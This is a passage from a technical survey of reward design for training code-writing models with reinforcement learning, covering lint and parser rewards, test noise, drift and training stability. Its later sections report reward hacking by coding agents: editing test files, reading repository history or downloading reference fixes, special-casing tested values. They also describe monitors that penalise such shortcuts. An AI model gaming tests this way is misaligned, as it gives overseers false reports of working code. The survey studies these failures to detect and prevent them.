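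A mismatch between the prompt and the tests might explain some of it. DiffuCoder solves more than half of HumanEval, so a test reward near zero on AceCode is surprising, even for hard problems. The study's prompt asks for a script that reads input and prints the answer. If AceCode's tests instead call a function by name, as HumanEval's do, a correct script would fail all of them. The reward would then be sparse even when the model could solve the problems.

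### Large changes from almost no signal

In three of the DiffuCoder runs, the rewards varied too little to give the model much to learn from. Tests almost always gave 0, while the format and parser rewards soon approached 1 for nearly every program in the study's training curves. The runs finished at 53.9% on HumanEval with tests, 65.2% with the format reward and 52.0% with the parser reward, so they can't all have left the model near its starting score. The format reward beat the parser reward by 65 programs out of 492, the same margin by which Pylint beat the tests.

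DiffuCoder's score can therefore change by 13 points for reasons other than information about correctness. The cause might be chance or a side effect of the reward. For example, the parser rejects programs that the 256-token limit cuts off, so training with the parser reward could favour short programs, which would hurt on LiveCodeBench's longer problems. Pylint's reward creates the same pressure because it also requires code that parses, but it deducts less for each style message in a longer program. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how much of the 13 points is chance.

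Rare rewards can also have a disproportionately large effect on a model. The study used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. After many batches without rewards, that typical size is close to zero, so even one rewarded program produces a full-sized step. Momentum then keeps moving the parameters in the same direction. With the study's momentum settings, and in the idealised case where every other gradient is zero, a single rewarded batch moves a parameter about as far as ten ordinary steps in the same direction. If the rewarded program passed only because of a weak test, the parameters would move a long way in an arbitrary direction.

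The study doesn't make clear whether the test reward was pass/fail or a pass rate, but this probably matters less. In Li and colleagues' results, the two finished within about two points of each other on pass@1, though the pass rate's early lead could matter more in a run that goes through the data only once.

Dream-Coder's results are even harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues released a base model and an Instruct model, and they had already trained the Instruct model with reinforcement learning on tests. Ouyang and colleagues say they started from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. If they actually used the released Instruct model, it may have had little room to improve, which would fit the small differences between rewards on HumanEval and MBPP.

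On LiveCodeBench, all five single-reward runs of Dream-Coder scored 8.1% or less, compared with about 20% in the published evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that training on tests made the model collapse, but the Pylint run did almost as badly. In their results, DiffuCoder also scores well above Dream-Coder, while Li, Zhang and colleagues found that Dream-Coder solved about twice as many problems as DiffuCoder. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, so the evaluations may have used different sets, but that would not easily reverse the ranking. The 256-token limit may have affected Dream-Coder more than DiffuCoder, or all five training runs may have made Dream-Coder worse.

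### Random rewards as a control

Comparisons of this kind need a control reward with no information about correctness, because research on mathematics problems shows that models can improve even when trained on such a reward. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on random rewards, on rewards for the answer's format and on rewards for wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the models still improved significantly on standard benchmarks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

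The effect depended strongly on the model and the benchmark. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

The first concerns the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a replication, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy with and without the template used for reinforcement learning. It argues that the unfamiliar template made the untrained model look worse than it was, so much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its accuracy without the template. Something similar could happen with code. A model that sometimes puts its program where the evaluation software can't find it will improve on HumanEval once it learns the expected format, even if its programming stays the same. This would explain why the format reward did so well with DiffuCoder, but not why the parser reward, which also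 needs the software to find the code, did so badly.

Another explanation is memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training on meaningless rewards switches the Qwen model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the model could not have seen. HumanEval is an old and widely copied benchmark, so memorised solutions could affect its scores too, though the diffusion study doesn't test for this.

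A third explanation involves clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on changes in a token's probability. If the upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.1 reaches it at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 never can, because its limit would be 1.08. Clipping can therefore hold back rare tokens while common ones keep rising. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average, so even a small imbalance could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the form of code, which often helps it.

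Studies disagree about the size of this effect. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal and reported gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over tokens. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

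The prompt can matter even when it contains no problem to solve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy differed sharply between the two versions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, such as mathematical reasoning, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

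Similar effects could have influenced Ouyang and colleagues' runs. They prompted the model for working Python, so even an uninformative reward might strengthen useful coding habits. They also updated the model twice on each batch, so the second update could reach the clipping limit, although their limit of 1.5 was looser than usual. None of this shows that their gains were spurious, and the mathematics results may not apply to diffusion models that write code. But the format reward is the closest the study has to an uninformative control, and training with it came within two points of training with the Pylint reward on HumanEval.

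A better control would shuffle the real Pylint scores among the programs in each group before training on them. The rewards would have the same spread, but a program's reward would no longer depend on its quality. If the model still reached 67%, the differences in code quality measured by Pylint would not have caused the gain. If it stayed near its starting score while the unshuffled run improved, those differences probably would have caused the improvement.

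### Left-to-right models

The study's abstract also covers two ordinary left-to-right models, and it reports that Pylint improved performance in three of the four models overall. At least one left-to-right model must therefore have improved, so the benefit is probably not limited to diffusion models. But left-to-right models have also improved with random rewards in mathematics, so improvement alone doesn't show that the lint messages were responsible.

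The choice of problems could matter as much as the choice of reward. *ACECODER* (2025), which introduced the AceCode collection, trained left-to-right Qwen2.5 models with a pass/fail reward. It kept the quarter of the problems with lower average pass rates and higher variance, so that they were hard and the sampled programs differed. Problems that no sampled program solves have low pass rates but no variance, so this selection tends to remove them. Ouyang and colleagues selected their hard problems by pass rate alone, which could leave many problems where every program in a group fails. Their comparison may therefore favour tests less than one using *ACECODER*'s selection would.

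### Training a test writer on static checks alone

Static rewards succeeded more clearly on a different task, in which the model writes the tests. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, trained a 12-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's Codex to write unit tests in C#. Their method, RLSQM, analyses each test's syntax tree and never runs the test. It checks for desirable features, such as an assertion and a call to the method under test, and undesirable ones, such as repeated assertions and conditional logic.

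For one chosen feature, the reward is −1 if the test's syntax is wrong, 0 if the syntax is right but the test doesn't meet the requirement, and 1 if it does. When Codex is trained on several features, a valid test's reward is the sum of its rewards for each feature. Steenhoek and colleagues first fine-tuned Codex on its own tests that met the main requirements. They then trained a separate reward model to predict the analyser's score. Finally, they trained Codex with PPO, using the predicted scores as rewards and adding a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

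The best version combined the rewards for calling the method and for avoiding conditional logic. The table compares it with the original Codex. The columns aren't exactly comparable because the first covers the whole dataset of about 62,000 methods and the second covers only methods held out of training.

| Property of the generated tests | Original Codex | After RLSQM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax | 83.5% | 99.6% |
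| Contains an assertion | 69.2% | 96.5% |
| Calls the method under test | 63.4% | 90.8% |
| Repeats an assertion | 2.3% | 0.55% |
| Contains conditional logic or exception handling | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Unlike the diffusion study, this one reports the scores of the checkpoint where reinforcement learning started. RLSQM improved on the original Codex by up to 23.2 percentage points and on the fine-tuned version by up to 11.6, so static rewards improved results beyond what fine-tuning on good examples achieved.

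The assertion figure shows the effect of covariance, since the best version had no direct reward for assertions. When Steenhoek and colleagues rewarded one feature at a time, the reward for calling the method produced more assertions than the reward for assertions did. In their data, 34% of the calls appear inside an assertion, so reinforcing one also tends to reinforce the other. Adding more features to the reward didn't reliably improve the results. With all four, only 89.8% of the tests had an assertion and 84.7% called the method.

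A static reward might raise functional correctness through the same kind of association, but the association here was between two visible features of the code. Both features were also common before training. The rarer one appeared in 63% of the tests, so the policy had plenty of good examples to reinforce, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when success is rare.

Training was also fragile. When Steenhoek and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Codex, the model produced repetitive assertions or comments, or empty tests. An empty test has correct syntax and no conditional logic, so it earns the full reward when avoiding conditional logic is the only requirement. Starting from the fine-tuned model helped, as did choosing the checkpoint with the best overall quality on separate validation data.

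Most importantly, the static features were the goal of the training. Steenhoek and colleagues wanted tests that follow good practice, and they left to future work whether the tests compile, pass and cover the code. A test that calls the method and then asserts that true equals true would meet all five requirements in the table, but it would catch a bug only if the method crashed.

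## Training stability

Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that execution-free rewards make training more stable than tests do. Stability here can mean avoiding noisy updates, saturation or collapse. Updates are noisy when successes are rare, because each update depends on a handful of programs. The reward saturates when every rollout earns full marks, and the updates then stop. The policy collapses when its success rate falls sharply during training and doesn't recover. A static reward reduces the noise, but it tends to saturate sooner than a test-based reward and doesn't protect against collapse in general.

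### Noise and saturation

Ouyang and colleagues plotted the rewards during six training runs, one with tests alone and five with different mixtures of tests and static rewards. The format and parser rewards rose quickly and levelled off in every run that used them. The test reward stayed low and volatile in all six runs.

Some of that volatility comes from chance variation in the number of successes per batch. If a batch has 320 rollouts and each succeeds independently 1% of the time, it contains 3.2 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so one batch can easily have twice as many as the next. At a 0.1% success rate, about 73% of batches contain none. At 50%, the average is 160 and the standard deviation is only 9. A lint reward fluctuates even less. If its scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the batch average typically varies by less than 0.01.

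When few programs pass their tests, the updates are noisy. A batch with three passing programs moves the policy towards those three, including their accidental features, such as an odd variable name. These features differ between batches and their effects tend to cancel over a long run, so the noise mostly just slows training. A linter that rewards docstrings adds the same bias to every batch, so the bias persists however long training runs. A smooth reward curve therefore doesn't show that the policy is learning to write correct programs.

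Variation between repeated runs would measure stability more directly, but Ouyang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They capped the length of each gradient at 0.2, which limits the damage from an unusual batch but doesn't make the gradient's direction more reliable.

The format and parser curves level off once nearly every program gets the full reward. If 99% of programs pass a yes/no check, about 90% of groups of ten provide no learning signal, the same share as with a pass/fail test reward at 1% success. The remaining groups usually contain one program that fails the check. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that program an advantage of −3 and the other nine +0.33 each, even if all nine fail their tests.

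Yao and colleagues saw the same order when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on database tasks, using a reward that combined their security analyser with tests. The security reward levelled off before the test reward. In their example, the first program pasted user input into the query and joined the search conditions with AND where the task required OR. A later program used a safe parameterised query but still had the wrong condition. By the end of training, the policy got both right.

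In the middle stage, the security analyser gave full marks to a program that fetched the wrong rows. This early saturation did little harm because test results still differed between programs, and adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which programs score above average. But the untrained model already passed all the tests on 41% of the benchmark's problems. If success had been rare, most programs would have failed the tests and received the same security score, leaving the policy with almost nothing to learn from.

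### Dividing by the standard deviation

Even when a static reward hasn't saturated, GRPO can magnify small differences in it because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all ten programs in a group fail their tests, and five have a lint reward of 0.80 and five have 0.82, a gap equal to one style message in a 50-statement program. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the division turns advantages of −0.01 and +0.01 into −1 and +1. Under a pass/fail reward, one success among ten gets +3 and each failure gets −0.33.

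The successful program gets three times the advantage of a slightly tidier one, but the two groups have equal weight overall. In both, the squared advantages add up to 10:

10 × 1² = 10

3² + 9 × (1/3)² = 10

The same is true of any group of ten whose rewards aren't all equal. If the gradients for different programs are unrelated and similar in length, the two groups produce updates of about the same length. Without the division, the update from the group with the success would be about 30 times as long.

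This matters most when a small lint bonus is added to a test reward. At 1% success, about nine groups in ten contain no success, and in those groups only the lint scores differ. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation, and both shrink by the same factor. GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *Checking the Checkers*. The constant damps these updates only if it is large enough relative to the standard deviation.

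Wang and colleagues tested the division with VeRPO's reward. The model scored 38.05 on Codeforces problems with the division and 40.44 without it. Scores on the other four benchmarks were also lower with the division, by 0.08 to 1.43 points. The experiment used test rewards, so it doesn't measure the effect on lint scores. The effect isn't consistent across experiments with test rewards. In the pass-rate experiments by Li and colleagues, GRPO and RLOO, which doesn't divide, finished within half a point of each other on pass@1.

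Leaving out the division also weakens static rewards, because lint scores that differ only slightly then have little influence next to a test reward. An alternative is keeping the division but switching off style rules or treating nearly equal scores as ties, which would remove some of the trivial differences before the division enlarges them.

### Collapse with a learned reward model

Noise and saturation slow or stop improvement, while collapse destroys abilities that the policy already had. Wang and colleagues observed a collapse when they replaced the test reward with scores from AceCodeRM-7B, a neural network trained to judge code quality. The policy could make up to four attempts at each problem. Its pass rate on the real tests was similar to that of the other runs at first, but it never clearly improved and collapsed after about 190 training steps. The runs with a pass/fail reward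 and with VeRPO remained stable.

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to programs unlike those in the reward model's training data. A learned model has to extrapolate to such programs, so it can score bad code highly. As the policy changes, it produces more unfamiliar programs, and training reinforces those the model overrates. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues don't report an experiment that isolates the cause. The same reward model didn't cause a collapse when the policy had only one attempt per problem.

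Fixed static tools don't have this weakness of learned reward models, because a parser applies the same grammar to familiar and unfamiliar programs, and Pylint counts the same kinds of message in both. But their scores can still become a worse measure of code quality as the policy changes, as happened when Steenhoek and colleagues' test-writing model degenerated into producing repetitive or empty tests. The VeRPO result is a reason to be cautious about learned reward models, but it doesn't show that static tools are safe.

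Wang and colleagues also describe execution feedback as inherently immune to this kind of shift. Running a program shows what it outputs on the given inputs, however unfamiliar the code is. But a fixed set of tests can still miss new kinds of mistake, and the results aren't always repeatable.

### Flaky tests and timeouts

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found flaky test suites in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 repository issues. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, ran the reference patch three times for each candidate training task and discarded tasks with inconsistent results. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from the public collection SWE-Gym and 9.4% from another, SWE-rebench.

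The machine running the tests can also change the result. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for running such tests, reports that the reference patches for 15 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified got different verdicts under different conditions. Blocking outgoing network traffic affected 11 of them. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) reports that sandbox bugs had corrupted the test results for roughly 6 to 7% of samples, and that many of the team's training failures came from the environment instead of the learning algorithm.

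Timeouts are a common cause of inconsistent rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) notes that in a local sandbox, whether a program finishes in time can depend on how busy the machine is. In another of its examples, an automatically generated test exposed a wrong program, but the test's inputs were so demanding that most correct solutions timed out. Timeouts also penalise slow correct programs more often than fast ones, so the resulting errors aren't purely random.

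Running tests repeatedly before training catches some flaky ones. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results. Even many runs on one machine can miss tests that are flaky on another. When *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 known flaky tests on new hardware, only 62 (45.3%) gave inconsistent results, and 61 never varied in 100 runs.

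Flakiness can also depend on the policy's program. *Large Language Monkeys* describes two issues involving Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the model's solutions don't sort the items, so they pass only when the items happen to come out in the right order. The reference solutions sort them and always pass, so rerunning those solutions would never reveal the flakiness.

### How much random errors matter

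Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of such errors by flipping test results while training Qwen3-8B on MBPP. The table shows the best average test reward on separate problems for different ways of flipping 10% of the results.

| What each flip affected | Best test reward |
|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 |
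| Every result for one program | 0.864 |
| One test result for one program | 0.854 |

The first figure is an average of four runs, the second of six, and the last two of only two runs each. When flips affected whole groups, the reward late in training stayed within about two percentage points of the clean run's at flip rates up to 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%.

Whole-group flips do little damage because they reverse every advantage in the group at once. If a flip happens with probability q, the average advantage is

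(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A

which still points in the right direction as long as q is below one half. At q = 0.2, 60% of the original signal remains.

Reward errors that affect single programs are more serious when success is rare. If all ten programs in a group fail and an error flips every reward, the rewards are still equal and the group gives no training signal. If a flaky test wrongly passes just one of them, that program gets an advantage of +3, the same as a real success. If 0.1% of programs are correct and tests wrongly pass 0.5% of the others, about five in six passing programs are wrong. Plesner and colleagues' model started with an average test reward of 0.487, so their results don't show how well training would tolerate errors when success is rare.

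False passes that are unrelated to a program's content reward different mistakes each time, so their effects tend to cancel. *Checking the Checkers*, which surveys 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that the policy can learn to trigger can cause plateaus or collapse. It also reports a code experiment that compared false failures with false passes while keeping the average reward gap between correct and wrong programs the same. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false failures, and 14.6 when most were false passes.

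*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so rerunning the tests doesn't help and the mistakes don't cancel out. Before training, Yan and colleagues check that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. They rejected two SWE-bench Verified tasks because the empty patch passed.

Training software also needs a rule for programs that never get a test result. *Code-A1* (2026) retries a failed execution up to five times, then gives the program a reward of zero. *Code-A1* states that this produces no update because the whole group gets the same reward, which is true only if the sandbox fails for every program or the other programs also score zero. If the sandbox fails for one correct program while others pass, the correct program gets a negative advantage. Yan and colleagues avoid this by retrying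 after infrastructure failures and sampling a new attempt if there is still no result.

### Keeping the linter fixed

A linter gives the same program the same score every time, as long as the linter's version, rules and environment stay the same. For example, Pylint reports an error when it can't find an imported package, so a score can depend on which packages are installed.

Upgrading the static checker in the middle of a run could make the average reward jump even though the policy hasn't changed. PPO's value model would then have to learn to predict the new rewards. A uniform shift affects GRPO less because GRPO compares programs scored at about the same time, but a rule change can also alter how those programs rank. In the second-largest-value example, switching off the convention rules raises the short correct program's score from 0 to 10.

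The worst case is a training system whose machines run different versions of the static checker. Two identical programs in the same group could then get different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn even a tiny difference into a full-sized update. Ouyang and colleagues prevent this by fixing the checker's version and rules. Fixing the installed packages as well would remove the remaining variation.

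## How models earn each reward without correct code

Even a perfectly repeatable reward is only a measurable proxy for functional correctness. Training can raise the proxy while correctness stays flat or falls, which is known as drift. Training on static checks tends to drift towards code that contains so little that the checks find nothing wrong, while training on tests can drift towards programs that pass without doing what the task requires.

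### Why less code can score higher

A static check takes away reward for the faults it finds and gives nothing for doing the task. A program with fewer statements has fewer places for a fault. If each statement independently has a 5% chance of failing a yes/no check, a program with n statements gets the full reward with probability 0.95^n.

| Statements in the program | Chance of full reward |
|---|---|
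| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

If a group contains programs of many lengths, most of the clean ones are short. They get positive advantages, so the update makes short programs more likely. The remaining long programs still fail more often, so updates keep favoring short ones until nearly every program is clean. Empty files and files that contain only comments are always clean. A correct program can't earn more than an empty one, so the reward doesn't push the policy back towards doing the task.

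Yao and colleagues found in early experiments on security-related coding tasks that a model rewarded only for code quality learned to write empty code or comments. Their later reward gives −1 to code that doesn't run, but this rule alone wouldn't prevent the problem, because an empty Python file runs without errors.

Pylint's score favours short programs less strongly because it divides the deductions by the number of statements. If messages occur at a constant rate per statement, the average deduction is the same for long and short programs, apart from the floor at zero. A file with no statements doesn't even have a score, since the formula would divide by zero. But a trivial program can still get full marks, as in this answer to the second-largest-value task:

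```python
"""Find the second-largest distinct value in a list."""

def second_largest(values):
    """Return the second-largest distinct value."""
    return values[0]
```

It scores 10 and fails all four of the earlier tests. The division by length may help explain why DiffuCoder didn't collapse when Ouyang and colleagues trained it on Pylint's score alone. They also made only one pass through the data, which may have been too short for a collapse.

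A model can earn rewards from static checks by writing non-empty programs that don't work. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. In one run, the reward came only from a compiler and a linter. Each linter message subtracted 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02 points depending on its severity, and a failure to compile subtracted much more. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but their visual quality, as scored by another model, stopped improving. The trained model had learned to write a small valid skeleton with a header and a few labelled inputs, followed by repeated or placeholder text. These apps compiled but showed a blank page.

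The compile check in that experiment also opened each app in a browser, but this did not catch the failure because a blank page loads without errors and the check had no description of what the page should show. Quality improved again when Yang and colleagues added a language model that read the source code and judged whether it did the task.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models on web pages with judges that looked at source code and fixed screenshots. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. Output length stayed stable with a judge that scored recordings of simulated clicks and typing on the page. Because a linter that deducts points encourages shorter code and a judge that rewards detail encourages longer code, a sudden change in length in either direction is an easy-to-check warning sign.

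### Training on code quality alone

Yao and colleagues later measured the damage in a controlled comparison. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using only the quality reward in some runs and only the test pass rate in others. Their MyPy-based check provided the quality reward on APPS+, a filtered part of APPS. Their security analyser provided it on SecCodePLT+, which covers 17 kinds of security weakness, and on SafeSQL, which has database tasks.

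The table shows what happens when a model is trained on quality alone. A program works if it passes all its tests and is clean if the analyser finds nothing wrong.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Works, before | Works, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS+ | 0.5 billion | 19.7% | 4.4% | 21.8% | 99.8% |
| APPS+ | 3 billion | 49.9% | 46.6% | 14.1% | 93.8% |
| APPS+ | 7 billion | 59.0% | 56.5% | 15.8% | 94.4% |
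| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 7.3% | 36.0% | 92.7% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3 billion | 28.0% | 15.9% | 33.5% | 90.2% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7 billion | 29.9% | 34.1% | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| SafeSQL | 0.5 billion | 41.2% | 35.3% | 54.1% | 100% |
| SafeSQL | 3 billion | 60.0% | 55.3% | 45.9% | 100% |
| SafeSQL | 7 billion | 64.7% | 63.5% | 88.2% | 100% |

The smallest model did worst on APPS+. After training, 518 of its 519 programs were clean but only 23 worked, down from 102. The 7-billion-parameter model solved one fewer of the 85 problems on SafeSQL and seven more of the 164 on SecCodePLT+, which was the only increase in the table.

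On APPS+, the three models wrote about equally untidy code at the start, so the smallest one didn't have more to clean up. A plausible explanation is that a larger model can add type annotations to a solution it can already write, while a small model more often breaks its program when it changes the style, or turns to trivial programs because they are the easiest to make clean. Yao and colleagues didn't test this, and size alone doesn't account for every result. On SecCodePLT+, the 3-billion-parameter model lost about 43% of its working programs, the same proportion as the smallest model.

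The starting success rate fits the results about as well as model size does. In the five cases where at least 40% of programs worked before training, the model lost at most 14% of its working programs. In the four cases that started below 30%, the model lost 77%, 43% and 43% in three and gained 14% in the fourth. The smaller models also had the lower success rates, so the data can't separate the two explanations. If the success rate does matter, quality-only training is most dangerous for models that rarely write working programs, which are also the ones that most need an alternative to tests.

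These results may also understate the damage from a purely static reward. Yao and colleagues describe the −1 penalty for code that doesn't run as part of their mixed reward, and they kept the rest of the setup unchanged when they removed one of the two rewards. If the penalty remained, the quality-only models still got some feedback from execution, which would have discouraged programs that crash.

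Training on tests alone had the opposite effect. On SafeSQL, the smallest model's share of working programs rose from 41.2% to 77.6%, but its share of secure programs fell from 54.1% to 4.7%. The largest model's share of secure programs fell even further, from 88.2% to 5.9%. The tests check whether a query returns the right rows, which an unsafe query can also do.

The steep fall in the share of secure programs suggests that programs with unsafe queries passed the tests more often, perhaps because such queries are simpler to write. If passing had been uncorrelated with security, the share should have stayed roughly the same. On APPS+, test-only training had a small effect, moving the share of clean programs by less than five points in all three models.

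### Wrong programs that pass

An incomplete test suite can reward wrong programs even when the policy isn't exploiting anything. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often wrong programs passed the tests in the training data for SWE-agent-LM, a 32-billion-parameter model. The model learned by imitating 5,016 attempts by coding agents to repair planted bugs. Each attempt was kept because its patch passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model learned, much as a reward would.

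For 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, Rajan ran both versions on the same inputs. The results differed on at least one input in 60.7% of cases, and on an input described in the bug report in 19.4%. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in output order. A language model reviewed the patches in that 19.4% and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. A second model agreed on 56 of these and marked 32 more as wrong. No person labelled the cases, so the rate is approximate. The rate was 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in Open-SWE-Traces, two other training sets.

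One of the wrong patches loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Another had a special case for the exact value used in the test. Both passed, so they would earn the same test-based reward as a real fix.

Wrong programs that pass the tests become more common when a model is trying to write them. Rajan asked Claude models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 found one on 57.8%. Both models could see part of the reference fix, which a policy in training normally couldn't. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, but the comparison shows that a stronger model finds more gaps in the same tests. A test suite that worked well as a reward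 early in training may therefore be too weak later.

Incomplete tests, like flaky tests, do more harm when success is rare, because wrong programs then make up a larger share of the programs that pass.

### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also reject correct code, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentions or a particular wording in an error message. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. If every correct solution fails, the group looks the same as one for a very hard task.

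Success therefore seems rare partly because some tasks are faulty. To find such tasks, the Qwen Team built an agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the instructions are clear enough to follow and whether the tests match them. Some faulty tasks had instructions that referred to private chat messages, and others had tests that expected a spelling mistake in the output. Tasks that one of the team's models never solved were much more likely to be judged faulty than tasks it usually solved.

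Even in its best configuration, the judge made mistakes. Human annotators agreed with 76% of its approvals for matching tests, and it approved 87% of the tasks they had approved. Removing the tasks it rejected still improved training results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

Faults outside the tests can look the same. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists incomplete repository builds among the problems its developers met, and it reports a failed setup as such instead of giving a reward of zero. Otherwise, every attempt on the task would fail regardless of what the policy wrote.

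Larger groups don't help on a task that no correct program can pass. A static reward makes matters worse in one respect, because it still gives such a group a usable signal, so the policy learns from differences in style on a task that should have been removed. The reward curve doesn't show the problem.

### Passing by a shortcut

Reward hacking, the more serious way to pass without solving the task, means that the policy exploits how the software computes the reward. An agent might find the official fix in the repository's history or on the internet, change the tests, or write a program that returns stored answers for the tested inputs. It doesn't have to intend to cheat, because if one attempt happens to pass this way, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

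Such behaviour is common where the environment allows it. *LEGO-RL* reports that before defences were added, agents read the repository's history in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%.

The Qwen Team had already removed later commits from its repositories and blocked network access on tasks that didn't need it. These measures stopped several shortcuts from helping. Agents that interfered with the tests or the scoring software, for example, passed less often than average. But in 4.3% of attempts, agents still obtained a copy of the solution, and 72.3% of these attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

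The Qwen Team then added a monitor to the training. The monitor examines the full record of an attempt, including the commands, network requests and edited files, and lowers the reward for known kinds of shortcut. Another agent regularly reviews recent attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives the results for a Qwen-Turbo model, averaged over three SWE-bench benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the other two.

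| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with no detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Pass with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed less often overall than the unmonitored one, but it passed without a detected shortcut much more often. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the worse model. During the unmonitored run, the pass rate stayed high even as the share of passes without a shortcut fell sharply late in training.

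The same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so a shortcut it couldn't detect would count as a clean pass in both columns. The first column may also understate what the unmonitored model could do, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks for which it looked up a solution.

When success is rare, shortcuts are more likely to become the model's main way of earning reward, because few correct programs are rewarded alongside them. Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes by using a shortcut. If the other 15 fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9. If seven correct programs also pass, all eight get an advantage of +1.

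In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. A model could earn the full reward by passing either a thorough test suite or a weaker, exploitable check. Across 325 runs, they recorded when at least half of the programs exploited the weaker check. Models that exploited it more often before training didn't always reach this point sooner.

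The shortcut took over sooner when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct programs compete with the shortcut. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could also speed up the takeover, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. However, the number of problems per update stayed the same, so runs with larger groups also generated more programs in total. Both changes are common responses to rare success, but they can amplify a loophole as well as real solutions.

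### How Beam's developers check their rewards

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, November 2026) describes how one company tried to catch all of these faults when training Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model for coding and other tasks. The team started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million.

Before training on software engineering tasks, two agents examine the tests. One looks for correct programs that would fail and, where practical, writes an alternative solution that fits the instructions and runs the tests on it. The other looks for wrong programs that would pass. It lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to write an incomplete solution that passes them. The team discards any task that fails these checks.

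During training, the team runs each patch in a separate environment, so that changes the agent made to its own machine can't affect the result. When a patch passes, a judge reads the code and the tests, and the reward becomes zero if the judge finds a successful hack. When no attempt in a group passes, another set of judges decides whether the task is really difficult or has unclear requirements, a broken environment, or faulty grading. Every attempt gets zero reward in all four cases, but only real difficulty calls for a denser reward or more sampling.

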